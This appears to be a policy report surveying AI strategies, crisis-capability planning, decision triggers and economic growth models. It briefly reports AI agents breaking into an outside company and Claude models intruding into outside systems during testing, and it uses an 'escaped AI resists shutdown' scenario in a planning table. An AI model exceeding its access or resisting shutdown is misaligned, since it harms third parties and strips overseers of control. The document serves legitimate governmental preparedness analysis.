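A 5% advantage is decisive only when the costs of AI nearly cancel out its benefits. If accidents stay small, the head start matters far more and, Jackson accepts, resilience is less critical. In the worst scenario, a country needs an advantage in protection much larger than 5%, because accidents abroad would spread to it even if it used no AI itself. In July 2026, Jackson judged that damage so far had been relatively modest and had mostly affected those who caused it. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an outside company.

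Most of his measures concern how people use AI rather than how companies build it:

- Individuals would keep some money in an account that their AI agent can't reach.
- Firms would limit what agents can access and how many orders they can place in an hour, and keep a switch to stop them.
- Operators of power grids and other infrastructure would preserve ways to run it without AI.
- State and local governments would check in advance whether they have the authority, and the technical means, to cut off a data centre whose AI is disrupting the grid.
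- National governments would help displaced workers, partly to prevent unrest, and settle who pays for accidents too large for private insurers.

Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy prepares mainly for a hostile state, but most of these measures also help when nobody intended harm. They work even if investigators can't tell whether an incident was an attack or a mistake.

It is hard to get enough people to act on resilience. Jackson notes that a firm may see little point in protecting itself if a careless supplier can still pass on the damage. Governments have a similar problem, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, because resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict an AI company. They add that blaming the company is also more satisfying.

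### How far China follows this model

China's official plans give more weight to using AI than to reaching AGI. Jackson reports that the AI+ Initiative also calls for risk monitoring, early warnings and emergency response, and that the latest five-year plan would establish risk management throughout an AI system's life. Neither document presents these measures as a way to outperform other countries. Jackson finds that the US AI Action Plan also doesn't present risk management as a competitive advantage, and that it focuses mainly on gaining an advantage through fast development and deployment.

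Analysts disagree about how well China spreads technology. Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in deployment, with AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. But Ding told a Senate committee in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023) that China was far from being a science and technology superpower if one considered its ability to spread technology. He told ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that this ability lagged behind China's ability to innovate.

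Ding's testimony predates the AI+ Initiative, but the two assessments also measure different things. A ministry can order a port to install AI much more easily than it can order thousands of small manufacturers to find profitable uses for it. Ding's history stresses the value of decentralised systems, so a central plan with broad targets follows his theory only in part.

Chinese leaders also still value invention. *The Innovation Fallacy* (Ding, 2024) quotes Xi Jinping speaking in 2018 of the power of "disruptive technological innovation" to change history. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba openly pursue AGI. This doesn't conflict with the state's plans, because a model built on the way to AGI can also run a warehouse. But a foreign government that read only the official documents would underestimate how interested Chinese companies are in the sprint to AGI.

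### Where the two camps agree

In April 2025, the month Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay, members of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. That November, contributors to both works published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

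They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, which they define as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within a decade. Workers who lost one task could not count on moving to another, because AI would be better at learning that too.

Their shared policies don't depend on when AGI arrives. Developers should disclose their safety measures and submit to independent audits, and the law should protect whistleblowers. Governments need enough expertise of their own to follow what the companies are doing. Current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres. The authors generally welcome the spread of AI through the economy, partly because it lets defenders practise with the tools that attackers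 will use. They all regard a secret intelligence explosion as dangerous, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't expect one.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about how strong AGI could come about. They think developers can't build it in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* argues that automated AI research could, more likely than not, produce strong AGI within a decade. It also predicts that monitoring and other outside controls will fail against superhuman systems, so it treats as essential solving alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. Narayanan and Kapoor find alignment useful but trust the outside controls more.

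One of the shared predictions already looks less secure. The joint essay predicted that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, though the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". A year later, the AI Futures Project gave comparable AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028.

Agreement between the two camps has not produced laws. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had not yet seen concrete federal action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. The White House accord signed in September provides for outside audits, but it is voluntary.

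## The case for preparing for many futures at once

Each of the four strategies described so far suits some futures far better than others. The fifth is for governments that can't tell which future they will face. These governments take the steps that help in most futures, agree in advance which events would justify further steps, and change course as the evidence changes.

American leaders have often foreseen a trend without planning for its most severe form. *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (Chorev and Predd, 2025) cites the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Officials could see many of the underlying forces, but they still had to remake their strategies in a hurry. Chorev and Predd want leaders to be ready to adapt whether they are bullish or bearish about AI.

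### Britain's influenza plan and its view of AI

From 2008 to 2020, an influenza pandemic topped Britain's register of national risks. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses Britain's preparations as an example of a plan fitted to one scenario. Officials correctly foresaw a pandemic, but they did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread the disease, as happened with COVID-19. That was enough to make the response ineffective, because asking people to stay at home once they feel ill does nothing about carriers who feel well. Mass testing, by contrast, is useful against many diseases, whatever their symptoms.

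Mengesha and colleagues see a similar weakness in how Britain plans for AI. Officials rank national risks by likelihood and impact, which is hard to do for events that have never happened. They leave out emerging risks more than two years away, and any they expect less than once in 100,000 years. They also class AI as a chronic risk, a long-running pressure on society, rather than an acute one that could cause a sudden emergency.

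The National Capabilities Assessment is Britain's only active route to preparing for an AI emergency. The assessment tests what the government could do in a crisis, and in 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities. But nobody in government has the job of working out which capabilities an AI crisis would require across departments.

### Choosing without agreed odds

Under deep uncertainty, experts can't agree on the odds of different futures and may not know all the possible ones, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a poor guide. Suppose a government must choose between two plans. The first is worth 100 points if AI outperforms top human experts before 2028, and nothing otherwise. The second, more flexible plan is worth 60 points either way. The first plan has the higher expected value only if the chance of such AI before 2028 is above 60%. The AI Futures Project's estimates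 run from 35% to 65%, so even one group's forecasts don't settle the choice.

Planners can instead compare regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the future that occurs. The first plan's largest regret is 60 points, if the AI doesn't arrive, while the flexible plan's largest regret is 40 points, if it does. A government that wants to limit its largest regret can therefore choose the flexible plan without deciding how likely the AI is to arrive, although it still has to judge how well each plan would work.

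Researchers developed this approach in the early 2000s, and planners in US defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection use versions of it. A bank supervisor, for example, can check whether a bank would survive a severe recession without estimating when one will come. For AI, the steps would be:

1. Officials define an acceptable result, such as keeping hospitals open during an AI-enabled cyberattack.
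2. They describe a wide range of futures, including some they think unlikely.
3. They test each measure in every future and note where it fails.
4. They adopt the measures that do acceptably well in most futures, and add cheap protection against the worst ones.
5. They choose signposts to watch, prepare a response to each, and repeat the exercise when one appears.

### Three ways to set out the choices

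The British government has published a set of futures for step 2. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five and scores each from 1 to 5 on six uncertainties, but gives no likelihoods. A high score for distribution means that many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and a high score for security means that AI stays under control and attackers do limited damage.

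| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than today's. The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios have equally capable AI but different labour markets. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. In the second, most companies automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely, only half of the displaced workers find new work, and much of the profit goes abroad. A retraining scheme that works in the first could fail in the second, even though a test of the AI's abilities would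 give the same result in both.

The Government Office for Science's scenarios leave out the future that supporters of gradual planning expect, in which AI becomes highly capable but spreads slowly. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of at least 4. The Office acknowledges that it generally assumed better AI would be used more widely, and that legal, organisational or cultural barriers could prevent this.

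Departments can narrow the range further. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only the last three. This let it concentrate on how the health service would use and govern advanced AI. But a hospital plan that depends on highly reliable AI also needs testing against a scenario where AI still makes too many mistakes.

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the government, use only three uncertainties. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs, they ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two possible answers to each question produce eight possible worlds.

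The best export policy differs sharply between these futures. If superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip controls as far as the government could enforce them. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is racing, they think controls would be less useful and might even make it harder for American companies to spread their systems abroad.

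They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely as a base case, then hedge against the most dangerous ones. Officials should have a plan ready for all eight worlds and know which policies they could reverse. If the government refuses an export licence today, it can still grant one next year, but it can't easily recover chips it has let a company sell. That favours caution, although a foreign customer who switches to Chinese chips in the meantime may not come back.

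Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, compare six possible strategies rather than six futures. The following list relies on Pascal's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, a summary written by ChatGPT, so RAND's own wording may differ:

- preserve responsible American leadership in AI technology
- speed up the spread and use of AI at home
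- make the United States the centre of global AI networks, including chips, cloud services and data centres
- ensure that AI in the United States is safe and behaves as people intend
- maximise the benefits that the American people share
- maximise the benefits that the world community shares

The British scenarios and the eight worlds mostly vary conditions that a government doesn't fully control, while Mazarr and Agachi's strategies vary what it tries to achieve. Officials need both lists so that they can test each strategy in each future. For example, putting the United States at the centre of global networks looks attractive if AI progress levels off and copying is easy, because market share then matters more than a brief technical lead. That strategy offers much less protection if superintelligence escapes human control.

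### From scenarios to capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues think AI scenarios remain underused because nobody turns them into a list of what a government must be able to do. They start with four classes of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological dangers from AI, and cybersecurity dangers from AI. For each class, they choose three distinctions, each with two options. In cybersecurity, these are whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the capability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. They then look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations and, if several fit, choose the most severe.

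The aim of preparing for many futures at once is to make the choice of scenarios less arbitrary. When the US Federal Emergency Management Agency drew up a list of national capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat.

The team lists 65 government capabilities, each consisting of an action and a target, such as containing a model already in use. In each scenario, a rater first applies three yes-or-no tests, or gates:

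- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in time?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3, one for effectiveness and one for the harm or cost of the response itself. Each scenario also has a severity score: 1 for national harm, 2 for a global catastrophe and 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

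A decision rule turns these ratings into priorities. The *no-regret* rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is applicable and scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects. The *worst-case* rule counts only the scenarios with a severity of 3 in which the capability is necessary and scores at least 2 for effectiveness.

The table shows an invented example with three capabilities and four scenarios. The first number in each cell is the effectiveness score and the second is the side-effects score. "N" means necessary and a dash means not applicable.

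| Capability | Hackers shut down hospitals (severity 1) | Engineered pathogen spreads (severity 2) | Plotters use AI to seize power (severity 2) | Escaped AI resists shutdown (severity 3) | No-regret count | Worst-case count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency with contacts at AI companies | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Emergency vaccine production | – | 3, 1, N | – | – | 1 | 0 |
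| Power to cut off data centres | 2, 3 | – | 2, 3 | 3, 3, N | 0 | 1 |

The lead agency ranks first under the no-regret rule because it helps in every scenario and does little harm. It fails the worst-case rule because another ministry could take over, though more slowly. The power to cut off data centres fails the no-regret rule everywhere because it would also disconnect hospitals, banks and other innocent users, but it is the only capability that passes the worst-case rule.

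If engineers found a way to disconnect one customer rather than a whole building, the side-effects score might fall from 3 to 2, and the cut-off power would then pass the no-regret rule in three scenarios. The results depend as much on the choice of scenarios as on design. If two more pathogen outbreaks replaced the hospital attack and the seizure of power, vaccine production would pass in three scenarios instead of one.

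Neither rule includes the deployable gate, which officials can use to identify what they must prepare in advance. A government might have weeks to choose a lead agency as a disease spreads, but only hours to do so after an AI escapes.

### What the pilot found

In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules. If a full study found the same, governments could start on coordination before agreeing how much risk to accept. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model already in use passed in 32%, the highest share.

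Loss-of-control scenarios were particularly demanding. Some required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with 11 might still fail. The raters also thought governments could improvise less of their response to loss of control and concentrated power than to biological and cyber crises, for which more of the necessary systems already exist.

A scenario called "Winning the AGI Race" required none of the 13 capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues think the list may be missing a capability, or that emergency response may be the wrong way to address the problem.

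The team doesn't hold strongly to any of these results. Its own members supplied the ratings, and a full study would require thousands of expert judgements. The ratings also assume a generally competent government, so each country would have to check what its own agencies can do.

The "no-regret" label can also mislead, because the method leaves out the money a government wastes if it prepares for a crisis that never comes. Every scenario in the library is a crisis, and the side-effects score covers harm only when a government uses a capability. When the team compared its library with the British scenarios, only 14% of it fitted Slow Burn. The omission hardly matters for a lead agency, which is cheap, but it does for a large reserve of computing power or factories.

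### When to act

The capability matrix doesn't show when to act, so officials also need triggers, which are observable events that set off a response prepared in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, proposed requiring different evidence for different policies. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it.

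Security policy would depend on what AI has been shown to be able to do. A model that can help someone design a pathogen should worry officials as soon as it exists, even if no customer can use it yet. Officials therefore need access to models before release and the skill to test them. Sarma and colleagues recommend that they assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability would be far worse than building a testing centre too early.

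Economic policy would respond to observed effects, such as job losses, changes in wages and higher productivity, which may come years after AI gains the ability to cause them. If the government waits for evidence from the labour market, it can direct help to the people who need it. Support for research, skills and infrastructure would continue whatever the forecasts, because they take years to produce results.

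The weakness of this approach is that some effects happen too fast for governments to respond in time. Suppose a government promises emergency payments once 2% of workers have lost their jobs to AI. Official figures take three months to appear. The payment system takes six months to start if officials have already built it, and three years if they haven't. If job losses grow by 0.1 percentage points a month, payments start when losses have reached 2.9% with the system in place and 5.9% without it. If they grow by one percentage point a month, losses reach 11% and 41% before payments start.

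Sarma and colleagues accept that displacement could be too sudden for retraining to work, and say governments must prepare their response in advance. Doing so would help greatly in the example, but in the fast case more than a tenth of workers would still have lost their jobs by the time payments came. A government worried about that case would need an earlier trigger, such as trials at ordinary companies showing that AI can do whole jobs reliably.

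In security, too, a government that waits for a demonstration can act too late. When Anthropic's Claude models entered outside systems during testing, the test that revealed the capability also caused the intrusion. Officials need secure testing facilities before they can safely use test results as a trigger for action.

Triggers for revising a plan are also hard to define. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise longer timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or when it largely automates more than half of AI research. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that, by February 2026, AI could complete 12-hour software tasks about half the time. According to Naam's figures from real work at OpenAI, AI could achieve 80% success on tasks of up to about 16 minutes. A usable trigger would have to specify the tasks, the success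 rate and who measures it.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that automatic tripwires would work, because no single AI result has changed policy dramatically, even as AI passed professional exams and outgrew tests that researchers expected to last for years. They prefer to use indicators to prompt a review, since officials can't foresee the circumstances in which AI will cross a threshold. This avoids an automatic overreaction, but officials can also keep holding reviews without acting.

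Companies have tried firmer commitments, promising specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Mengesha and colleagues note that these thresholds differ between developers and that outsiders cannot reliably check whether a model has crossed one. A company can also rewrite its promise. Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. A government could make its own triggers harder to ignore by naming the agency that must act, giving it the necessary powers in advance, and setting a deadline for a public decision.

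### Measures that several reports support

Several reports with different views of the future recommend similar preparations:

- *Expertise and testing.* Sarma and colleagues want governments to have deep technical knowledge and be able to evaluate AI themselves. The joint essay by contributors to *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* also called for government expertise.
- *Tracking progress.* Sarma and colleagues would follow capability trends, while Sullivan and Feldman would have intelligence agencies watch how fast rivals copy breakthroughs and where China invests.
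- *Crisis plans and clear responsibility.* Mengesha and colleagues would choose a lead institution for each class of crisis and check its contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Mitre also asked for contingency plans.
- *Resilience.* Jackson recommends it against accidents, and Frelinger and Mueller against attack. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, whose scenarios range from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, also stresses it.
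- *International contacts.* Sarma and colleagues recommend forums for coordination, and Sullivan and Feldman want close work with allies.

There is less agreement about whether to expand computing power, because a measure can be no-regret only for people who share the goal it serves. Sullivan and Feldman consider chips, data centres and energy essential in most of their worlds, but they also want to preserve America's lead over China. Someone who would rather slow the race might regret having many more chips, because they could feed an intelligence explosion.

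### Hedging as an excuse for delay

Preparing for many futures can be a way to avoid difficult choices. A government can open a testing centre, run exercises and publish scenarios without deciding whether to restrict chip exports, change the tax system or negotiate a slowdown. Some choices, such as MAIM and Rideout, also exclude each other.

Waiting can remove options too. In Abraham and colleagues' model, an agreement to hold back becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. The monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare, so a government that wants to be able to sign such a deal at the start of 2029 should begin by the start of 2027, because missing that deadline would in effect mean rejecting the deal.

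Sarma and colleagues also warn that people can misuse urgency, justifying almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. They list the harms of acting too early or badly: rules that favour large companies over start-ups, barriers to open models, limits on defensive uses of AI, and research that nobody starts. These harms are easy to overlook because they are spread widely and often appear late.

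Officials still have to judge which futures are likely enough to justify expensive or irreversible decisions. Sullivan and Feldman accept this when they ask officials to choose a base case. Their approach at least makes that judgment explicit, so others can challenge it and officials can say what evidence would change their minds.

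## How large and how fast the economic change would be

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. Electric power, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all spread in that time without changing the long-run rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks AI could raise that rate, though slowly. In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, growth explodes within six years once AI does all software research.

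The strategies depend heavily on how much and how quickly economic growth rises. Governments could probably keep up by adjusting gradually if growth rose from 2% to 2.5% over half a century, but not if it passed 10% within 15 years.

### Why the tasks left to people limit growth

Economists often study automation by dividing production into tasks that either people or machines can do, with firms using whichever is cheaper. Suppose the staff of an insurance company spend 80% of their time reading documents and calculating payments, and 20% visiting damaged houses. AI then does all the paperwork instantly but can't visit houses. If all the staff switch to visits, the company can handle at most five times as many claims, however good the AI becomes at paperwork.

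If a share s of the work becomes instantaneous, and the rest takes as long as before and can't be replaced, output can rise to at most 1 / (1 − s) times its original level. Automating 80% of the work allows at most a fivefold increase, 95% a twentyfold increase and 99% a hundredfold increase. Automating the last few tasks can therefore raise output far more than automating the same number of earlier ones.

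Jones calls such tasks "weak links". A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the idea to the whole economy. Their result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how far a plentiful supply of some tasks can make up for a shortage of others. At 0 it can't at all. At 1 or above, no task is essential. They use 0.3. If machines perform without limit the tasks that account for a share s of all costs, output is multiplied by:

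(1 / (1 − s)) ^ (σ / (1 − σ))

The table applies this formula to four shares of US GDP. Software is about 2%, and cognitive work, roughly estimated as half of all pay, is about a third.

| Tasks that machines perform without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | +1% | +2% | +6% |
| Cognitive work (33%) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Four-fifths of all tasks (80%) | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
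| Nearly all tasks (95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Unlimited cognitive work would thus make the country only 19% richer if σ is 0.3, but more than three times as rich if σ is 0.75. Some evidence suggests that σ is low. Jones shows that information technology's share of US output has stayed small even as computers have become far cheaper and more widespread, as one would expect if cheap computing can't replace other things. Jones and Tonetti also cite an estimate of 0.4–0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, a related but different quantity. If σ were 0.45, automating cognitive work would make the country 39% richer, about twice the gain at 0.3.

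The formula also assumes that nothing else changes, so unlike in the insurance example, the people whose tasks disappear don't take up the remaining ones. If accountants retrained as electricians and nurses, output would rise further, so 19% is a cautious figure even with a low σ.

American history gives the task model some support. Jones and Tonetti estimate that, task by task, machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines and workers improved as they actually did, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. The gains came mainly from automating more tasks, because improving the machines on tasks they already did soon stopped helping much. The estimate depends on what they call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to find out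 which tasks firms had automated and when.

### When machines take over the last tasks

Human labor would no longer limit economic growth if machines could do every task. AGI alone would not be enough, because building, farming and nursing also need capable robots. With both, an economy can grow just by using machines to build more machines.

Suppose a country invests 20% of its output, owns machines and buildings worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of them a year to wear. New investment adds 8% a year to the stock, so after wear the stock grows by 3%. Today, that growth would slow if the workforce and technology stood still, because each worker would have more machines than they could use well. In a fully automated economy, the extra machines need no workers, so growth continues at 3%. If a new design makes all machines twice as productive, the same 20% investment rate adds 16% a year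 and growth rises to 11%. If productivity doubles again, growth reaches 27%.

Research can speed this up further. In standard growth models, doubling a country's workers and machines doubles its output even without new ideas. The additional researchers also find new ideas that every factory can use, so output more than doubles. The number of people doesn't grow in proportion to a country's income, but the number of AI workers could, because their owners can spend the income on more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes this as a fairly strong argument for explosive growth, but notes that institutions also matter and that more workers alone might not be enough.

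*Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the field by Trammell and Korinek, covers models with outcomes ranging from slower growth, or even a shrinking economy, to infinite output by a certain date. A prediction of infinite output is a sign that the equations have stopped describing the world, since land, energy and materials would run short first.

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures in which both production and research become steadily more automated. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the rate seen across private business since 1950. Growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and people in 2060 are 13% richer than they would have been on the old trend. In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as computers have. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some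 essential tasks, in which case it eventually falls to the rate at which people improve, which the simulation sets at 0.5% a year.

In the slow version, GDP would be almost the same for 75 years whether machines will eventually do every task or 3% of tasks will always need people. A government could therefore learn very little from GDP figures about which future it was in.

The results are also sensitive to small changes in the strength of the feedback between output and ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. In the case where human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear, with a population growing 1% a year, long-run growth is:

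Φ × 1% / (1 − Φ)

That gives 9% a year when Φ is 0.9 and 19% when it is 0.95. At 1 or above, growth never settles at a steady rate. The fast version has a Φ of 2.06. The slow version has a Φ of 0.95, so it is heading for growth of 19% a year, but it takes more than a century to get there. The paper is preliminary, and Jones's slides for a talk a month later showed somewhat faster growth in both versions.

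Weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying its dangers, because a chain needs all its links to work but an attacker has to break only one. Jones gives the example of an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and helps someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. This possible difference in timing supports Sarma and colleagues' proposal to require different evidence for security policy than for economic policy.

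### What the models assume

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated that over ten years firms would profitably use the AI of that time to automate about 4.6% of tasks, saving about 14% of the cost of each. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. Neither estimate includes AGI, and Acemoglu's is low largely because he expected AI to take over few tasks. His estimate shows what a cautious economist expected in 2024, but it is weak evidence about systems that now write most of the code at AI companies.

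Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) assumes that machines can do more complex tasks every year. They eventually do all work if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be; otherwise, some tasks always remain beyond them. The paper uses two dates for full automation, five and 20 years away, taken from a forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Enough automation can make output grow much faster, but wages collapse as the economy approaches full automation, because no employer needs to pay a person more than a machine costs. Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) adds that wages may fall even without full automation if automation advances too quickly.

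Davidson and colleagues combine two kinds of feedback. In the first, research sectors speed each other up, because better software helps design better chips and better chips run more AI systems that do research. In the second, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, so a loop too weak to sustain acceleration by itself can still contribute to an explosion.

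| Model | What machines take over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | About 4.6% of tasks in ten years | Productivity growth rises by less than 0.1 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | Same question, different inputs | Productivity growth rises by 0.7 points a year |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow | More tasks each year, at the historical pace | Growth of 2.5% by 2075 |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast | More tasks each year, at the pace of the computer industry | Growth of nearly 10% by 2040 |
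| Korinek and Suh, no maximum complexity | More tasks each year, but never all | No AGI |
| Korinek and Suh, maximum complexity | All tasks within five or 20 years | Output can take off; wages collapse |
| Davidson and colleagues | All software research and 5% of work in other sectors | Growth explodes within six years |

These results differ mainly because the economists use different amounts of automation in their models. Jones and Tonetti derive its pace from decades of American data, Korinek and Suh choose the pace, and Davidson and colleagues assume that software research is already fully automated. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough, and Jones and Tonetti's fast version gives the same result. Their main disagreement is over how soon machines could do the difficult tasks, and economic theory can't settle that.

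### Whether AI research could accelerate itself

AI research may be one of the first kinds of work to become fully automated, since it happens mostly on computers and its results are often easy to measure. Some people fear, and others hope, that this would cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers whether better software could cause one without more chips. Its 22 authors include researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

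AI could do the work of millions of researchers. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one test, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that took up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, and assume that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models. Even the low estimate of two million would far exceed the thousands of researchers at leading companies.

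More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest discoveries come first. Whether progress speeds up depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times the quality of AI software doubles each time research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, better software also adds to the effort. For example, if a program needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If r is above 1, doubling the researchers more than doubles the quality of the software, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas outweighs the growth in the workforce, and each doubling takes longer.

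Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The underlying figures average about 1.4, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start from an estimate that better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. The table compares an r of 1.4 with an r of 1 and an invented r of 0.6.

| r | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Time for nine doublings |
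|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | 1.5 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40 months |
| 0.6 | 4.5 months | 5.9 months | 13.6 months | 13 years |

With an r of 1.4, AI progress would be more than ten times as fast after about a year and a half. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* similarly concluded that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown.

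The estimates of r are uncertain, however. The 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend below 1, in one case down to 0.38. Research effort was measured by counting people who published papers, which misses people in neighbouring fields. Computing power also grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from more chips. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low.

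### Four frictions

Diminishing returns are already included in r. In fields such as farming, drug development and computer hardware, steady progress has required more and more researchers. Additional researchers can also duplicate one another's work. No one has tested these models on anything close to an economy that suddenly gains millions of researchers.

Research also needs computing power and data. OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other training that didn't go directly into a released model. The limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, but it might if small experiments predict what will work at full size. Internet text is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present pace after 2028. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming,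 where a computer can check the answers, but in biology it may still have to wait for laboratory results.

Some research tasks may remain difficult to automate, such as choosing which question is worth pursuing. These tasks would limit the gains from AI, as in the insurance example. If training a model involves two steps of equal cost and AI makes one of them free, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect such limits to produce "growth spurts" that end when the easy improvements run out.

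Finally, some processes take time. The largest training runs can last three months or more, which would be a serious limit if everything else took days. Developers can improve an existing model without retraining it from the beginning, or find ways to train faster, but nobody knows how much either will help.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without more people or computing power. This requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: the return to research effort, the research productivity gained for each point of AI capability, and the capability gained from better algorithms. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

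They set the first quantity at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the effort spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5, so the second must be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research productivity per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so replacing the older model with it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

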